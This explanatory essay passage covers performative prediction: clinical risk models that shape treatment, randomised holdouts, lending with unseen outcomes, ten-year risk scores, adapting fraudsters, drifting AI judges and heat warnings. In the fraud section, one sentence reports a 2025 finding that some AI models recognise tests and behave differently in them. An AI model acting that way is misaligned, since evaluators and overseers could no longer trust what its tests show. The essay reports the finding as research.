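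A harmful model can even score better after release. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and that when all of them had radiotherapy, 70 with slow-growing tumours and 50 with fast-growing ones survived six months. Under the new policy, the 70 stay the same but the 50 fall to 20, so 30 more patients die within six months. The model's AUROC still rises from 0.60 to 0.75, because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

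They also prove, for a simplified setting, that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for their decisions. If each patient group's predicted risk was right before and is still right, outcomes have not changed, so acting on the model achieved nothing. A hospital therefore has to track how many patients die or recover as well as the model's accuracy. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) makes the same distinction between a model's accuracy and its effect on patients.

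### How can a hospital find out whether its predictions matter?

The most direct test is to assign predictions at random and see whether the outcomes differ, which Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose doing before anyone trains a model. If the event rate is α₀ after a prediction of low risk and α₁ after a prediction of high risk, the number of people needed in each group is about

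N = 3.84 × [ 2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)² ] / [ 2(α₀ − α₁)² ].

In the first hospital, where the rates are 40% and 20%, the formula gives 41 patients per group. A test of that size would detect the effect only about half the time, and raising the chance of detection to 80% would take about 82 patients per group. If treatment lowered the risk only from 40% to 38%, the formula would give about 4,600 per group, and an 80% chance would take about 9,300. The test also assumes that predictions affect everyone alike, so it could miss a treatment that helps some patients and harms others. And it requires giving doctors meaningless predictions, which few hospitals would allow for a serious illness.

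### Recording treatment and modelling its effect

Recording who received treatment would not have helped the first hospital, because everyone there was treated. A second hospital where the untreated risk is 20% and the treatment does nothing would also record 1,000 treated patients and 200 heart attacks. Nobody could tell from such data, however much there was, which hospital should stop treating.

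If doctors treat only some patients, the untreated ones are usually healthier. Suppose 500 patients have a mild form of a disease, with a 20% risk of an adverse event if untreated, and 500 have a severe form, with a 60% risk. Doctors treat 100 of the mild cases and 400 of the severe ones. Of the 500 patients left untreated, 140 have the event, or 28%. A model built on these patients would put the whole group's untreated risk below the hospital's treatment threshold of 30%, although it is actually 40%.

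*The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example, applying a New Zealand model of cardiovascular risk to a 75-year-old smoker who takes medicine for high blood pressure. The model predicted a five-year risk of 15%. Changing the entry to no medicine lowered the predicted risk to 11%. The medicine probably does not raise her risk, but people who take it tend to have other health problems that the model does not include.

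Causal modelling is meant to correct for such differences by estimating each patient's risk with and without treatment. In the example with mild and severe cases, averaging their untreated risks, 20% and 60%, gives the correct 40%. This works only if the hospital recorded severity and doctors treated some, but not all, of the patients in each group. Researchers cannot tell from the data whether some other important difference went unrecorded.

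Hospitals also find it hard to record what a model changed, because a doctor who follows its advice might have chosen the same treatment without it. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* recommends tracking which patients a model's predictions have affected. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, consider this kind of direct recording impractical in most of the UK health system.

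### Withholding the score from some patients

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a randomised holdout. The hospital chooses some patients at random, does not calculate their scores, and retrains the model only on them. Patients who had a score but received no treatment cannot serve as the holdout, because the score influenced who received treatment.

If the first hospital withheld the score for 100 of its 1,000 patients, and doctors treated no one without a score, about 40 of those 100 would have a heart attack instead of 20. The retrained model would predict about 40%, with a standard error of 5 points, and the other 900 would keep their treatment. The total would be 220 heart attacks, compared with an average of 300 under ordinary retraining. In practice there could be fewer, since patients without a score can still receive any treatment their doctor thinks they need.

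Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues calculated the best holdout size for a risk score that doctors use to decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. Two methods gave holdouts of 10,271 and 13,313 women. The expected number of cases over five years was almost the same, at 8,172 and 8,164 respectively, so the exact size matters little. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the harm from imperfect scores in a population of N grows in proportion to N^(2/3) if the hospital uses holdouts, but in proportion to N if it retrains the score on treated patients or never updates it. In a population eight times as large, the harm would be four times as great with holdouts, rather than eight times.

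The ethical objection is that held-out patients bear a risk for the benefit of others. Chislett and colleagues compare three ways of choosing them. Random selection gives the most accurate model but takes place without consent. Choosing whole hospitals or districts at random lets each doctor treat all patients alike, but makes care worse in some places. Asking for volunteers respects patients' choice, but volunteers differ from other patients, so the retrained model may be wrong for groups that seldom volunteer. Chislett and colleagues doubt that even consent would justify a holdout where going without a score could cause serious harm. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that refusing to use a holdout can be less ethical, because a wrong score then harms everyone.

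### Outcomes that nobody sees

ECMWF can check a forecast whether it predicted sunshine or storms, but a lender sees repayment only from the people it lends to. If a lender accepts 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 of them default, the default rate among those accepted is 5%. Any number of the 400 rejected applicants might have defaulted, so the rate for all 1,000 lies somewhere between 3% and 43%. If the lender's model gave the rejected applicants an average risk of 30% and the true figure was 10%, the lender turned away 360 people who would have repaid, and it can't discover this from its records.

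A lender can fix this by accepting a random few of the applicants the model would reject. If it accepts 5% of them, 20,000 applications would yield 400 loans, enough to measure a 30% default rate to within about 4.5 percentage points. About 120 of those loans would default, which costs the lender money and leaves the borrowers in debt. The lender's decision also affects the outcome. As Gower-Winter and Krempl note, a high interest rate can push a borrower into default, and refusing a loan can push an applicant into bankruptcy. The experiment therefore measures the default rate only on the terms the lender offered.

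Medical researchers often have the same gap in their data. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted how patients would fare on ECMO. All 58 included only patients who had received it, yet 11 were meant to help doctors decide who should.

### Outcomes that arrive years later

Doctors in the UK use the QRISK3 model to decide who should take statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. It predicts the risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years, so nobody can fully check a prediction made today until 2036. ECMWF, by contrast, released six versions of its weather model AIFS Single in less than three years and could score each one within weeks.

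A model that slowly gets worse can do a lot of harm in that time. If the true risks fall by 2% a year because people smoke less, after ten years a fixed model will overestimate new patients' risk by about 22%, just as the first complete scores come in. Among 100,000 people with an average ten-year risk of 10%, about 1,000 would fall ill in the first year if the risk were spread evenly. Chance would change that number by only about 3%, so first-year results would reveal a large error, but not a fault that affects only the later years.

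The delay also makes the other problems harder. Many people start taking statins during the ten years, which lowers the risk that the model is supposed to predict, and a holdout group would have to go without scores for all ten years. More patients would make the early figures more precise but would not bring the ten-year results sooner.

### People who adapt to the model

The climate warms at the same rate whichever model ECMWF uses, but fraudsters look for whatever a bank's model misses. Suppose a model catches 90% of large fraudulent payments and 40% of small ones, and small payments make up 20% of fraudulent payments. It catches 80% overall. If fraudsters discover the weakness and the share of small payments rises to 70%, the same model catches only 55%. The bank can retrain on the new cases, but the fraudsters can change their methods again.

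*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats this as another form of performative prediction, because using the model changes the data it receives. Borrowers adapt too, and not always dishonestly. Paying off a debt to get a better credit score also makes someone a safer borrower, while moving the debt to an account the lender cannot see improves only the score.

A chronological holdout overstates how well a fraud model will do, because the thieves in the test data had not yet had a chance to adapt to it. Openness can also be riskier than it is in meteorology. ECMWF publishes its model weights and a list of known faults, which has no effect on the weather, but a bank that published the same information about its fraud model would help thieves evade it. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found in 2025 that some AI models can also recognise tests and behave differently in them.

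### Disputed truth

A better thermometer would settle most disagreements among meteorologists about the exact temperature at a place, but no instrument can settle which of two summaries of a patient's record is better. Even a diagnosis can depend on how the condition is defined, as it did in the tests of Epic's sepsis model.

Developers increasingly use a second AI model to judge the first model's answers, and the judge can change too. Suppose a system answers correctly 90% of the time and its judge misjudges 10% of both correct and incorrect answers. The measured accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. If an update halves the judge's error rate, the measured accuracy rises to 86%, although the system has not improved.

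*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends two checks. The team should regularly give the judge a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled, which reveals changes in the judge. Clinicians should also review new cases, including answers that the judge rejected, because the fixed set may no longer resemble current patients. These checks can find a judge's mistakes, but they cannot resolve a disagreement between clinicians about what a good answer is. When clinicians disagree, the team can report a separate score for each definition so that users can see how much the choice of definition matters.

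### No independent model

ECMWF can compare AIFS with the physics-based IFS and go back to the IFS if AIFS fails, though IFS forecasts are somewhat less accurate. Nobody has equations that predict which patients will deteriorate or which borrowers will default. A second statistical model trained on the same records is likely to share many of the first one's faults.

In a hospital, the closest substitute is the doctor's own judgement, as long as the model has not already influenced it. Adam and colleagues suggest asking doctors for their opinion before and after they see the model's prediction, but only for a random sample of patients, to avoid disrupting their work. The first opinion is an independent forecast to compare with the model's, and the difference between the two opinions shows how much the model influenced the doctor. Asking regularly would also keep doctors in practice, which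 matters if the hospital ever has to switch the model off.

### Weather warnings also change outcomes

Weather warnings can also change the outcomes a model predicts, because they can reduce the number of people harmed by heat even though they cannot change the temperature. Suppose a city predicts that a heatwave will send 300 people to hospital. It warns residents and opens cooled public rooms, and only 200 people need hospital care. In monitoring, the city's model would appear to overpredict. If the city retrained it on weeks with warnings, the model would underestimate the danger of heat, and the city might stop issuing the warnings that had kept people out of hospital. Forecasts of flood damage have the same problem if people respond by moving their belongings upstairs.

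Forecasters have an advantage here because they can separate the weather from its effects. For each possible weather outcome w and protective action a,

expected harm = Σ P(w) × E[ harm | w, a ].

Thermometers and rain gauges provide a check on P(w) that the city's actions do not affect. Only the second factor, the harm that a given kind of weather causes, depends on how people respond. A network that predicted hospital admissions directly from weather maps would not separate the two factors, so an error in its prediction could come from either. To measure the second factor on its own, the city would need to know what happens without a warning. It could not ethically withhold warnings from random districts, and heatwaves before the warnings began affected a different population and different buildings.

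### What better data could repair

Collecting more of the same records would solve few of these problems. Unseen outcomes are the easiest to fix, because randomly approved loans or holdouts supply the missing cases, if people accept the downsides. The same experiments can measure how predictions affect outcomes, but they don't remove that effect, so the team has to repeat the experiments as treatments and lending terms change. Regularly recording doctors' independent opinions would provide a comparison, though a less consistent one than a physics-based model.

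The other failures would remain even with excellent data. A prediction about a ten-year outcome cannot be checked for ten years. Records of past fraud cannot show how fraudsters will respond to a new model, and collecting more labels will not make people agree on what counts as a good answer.
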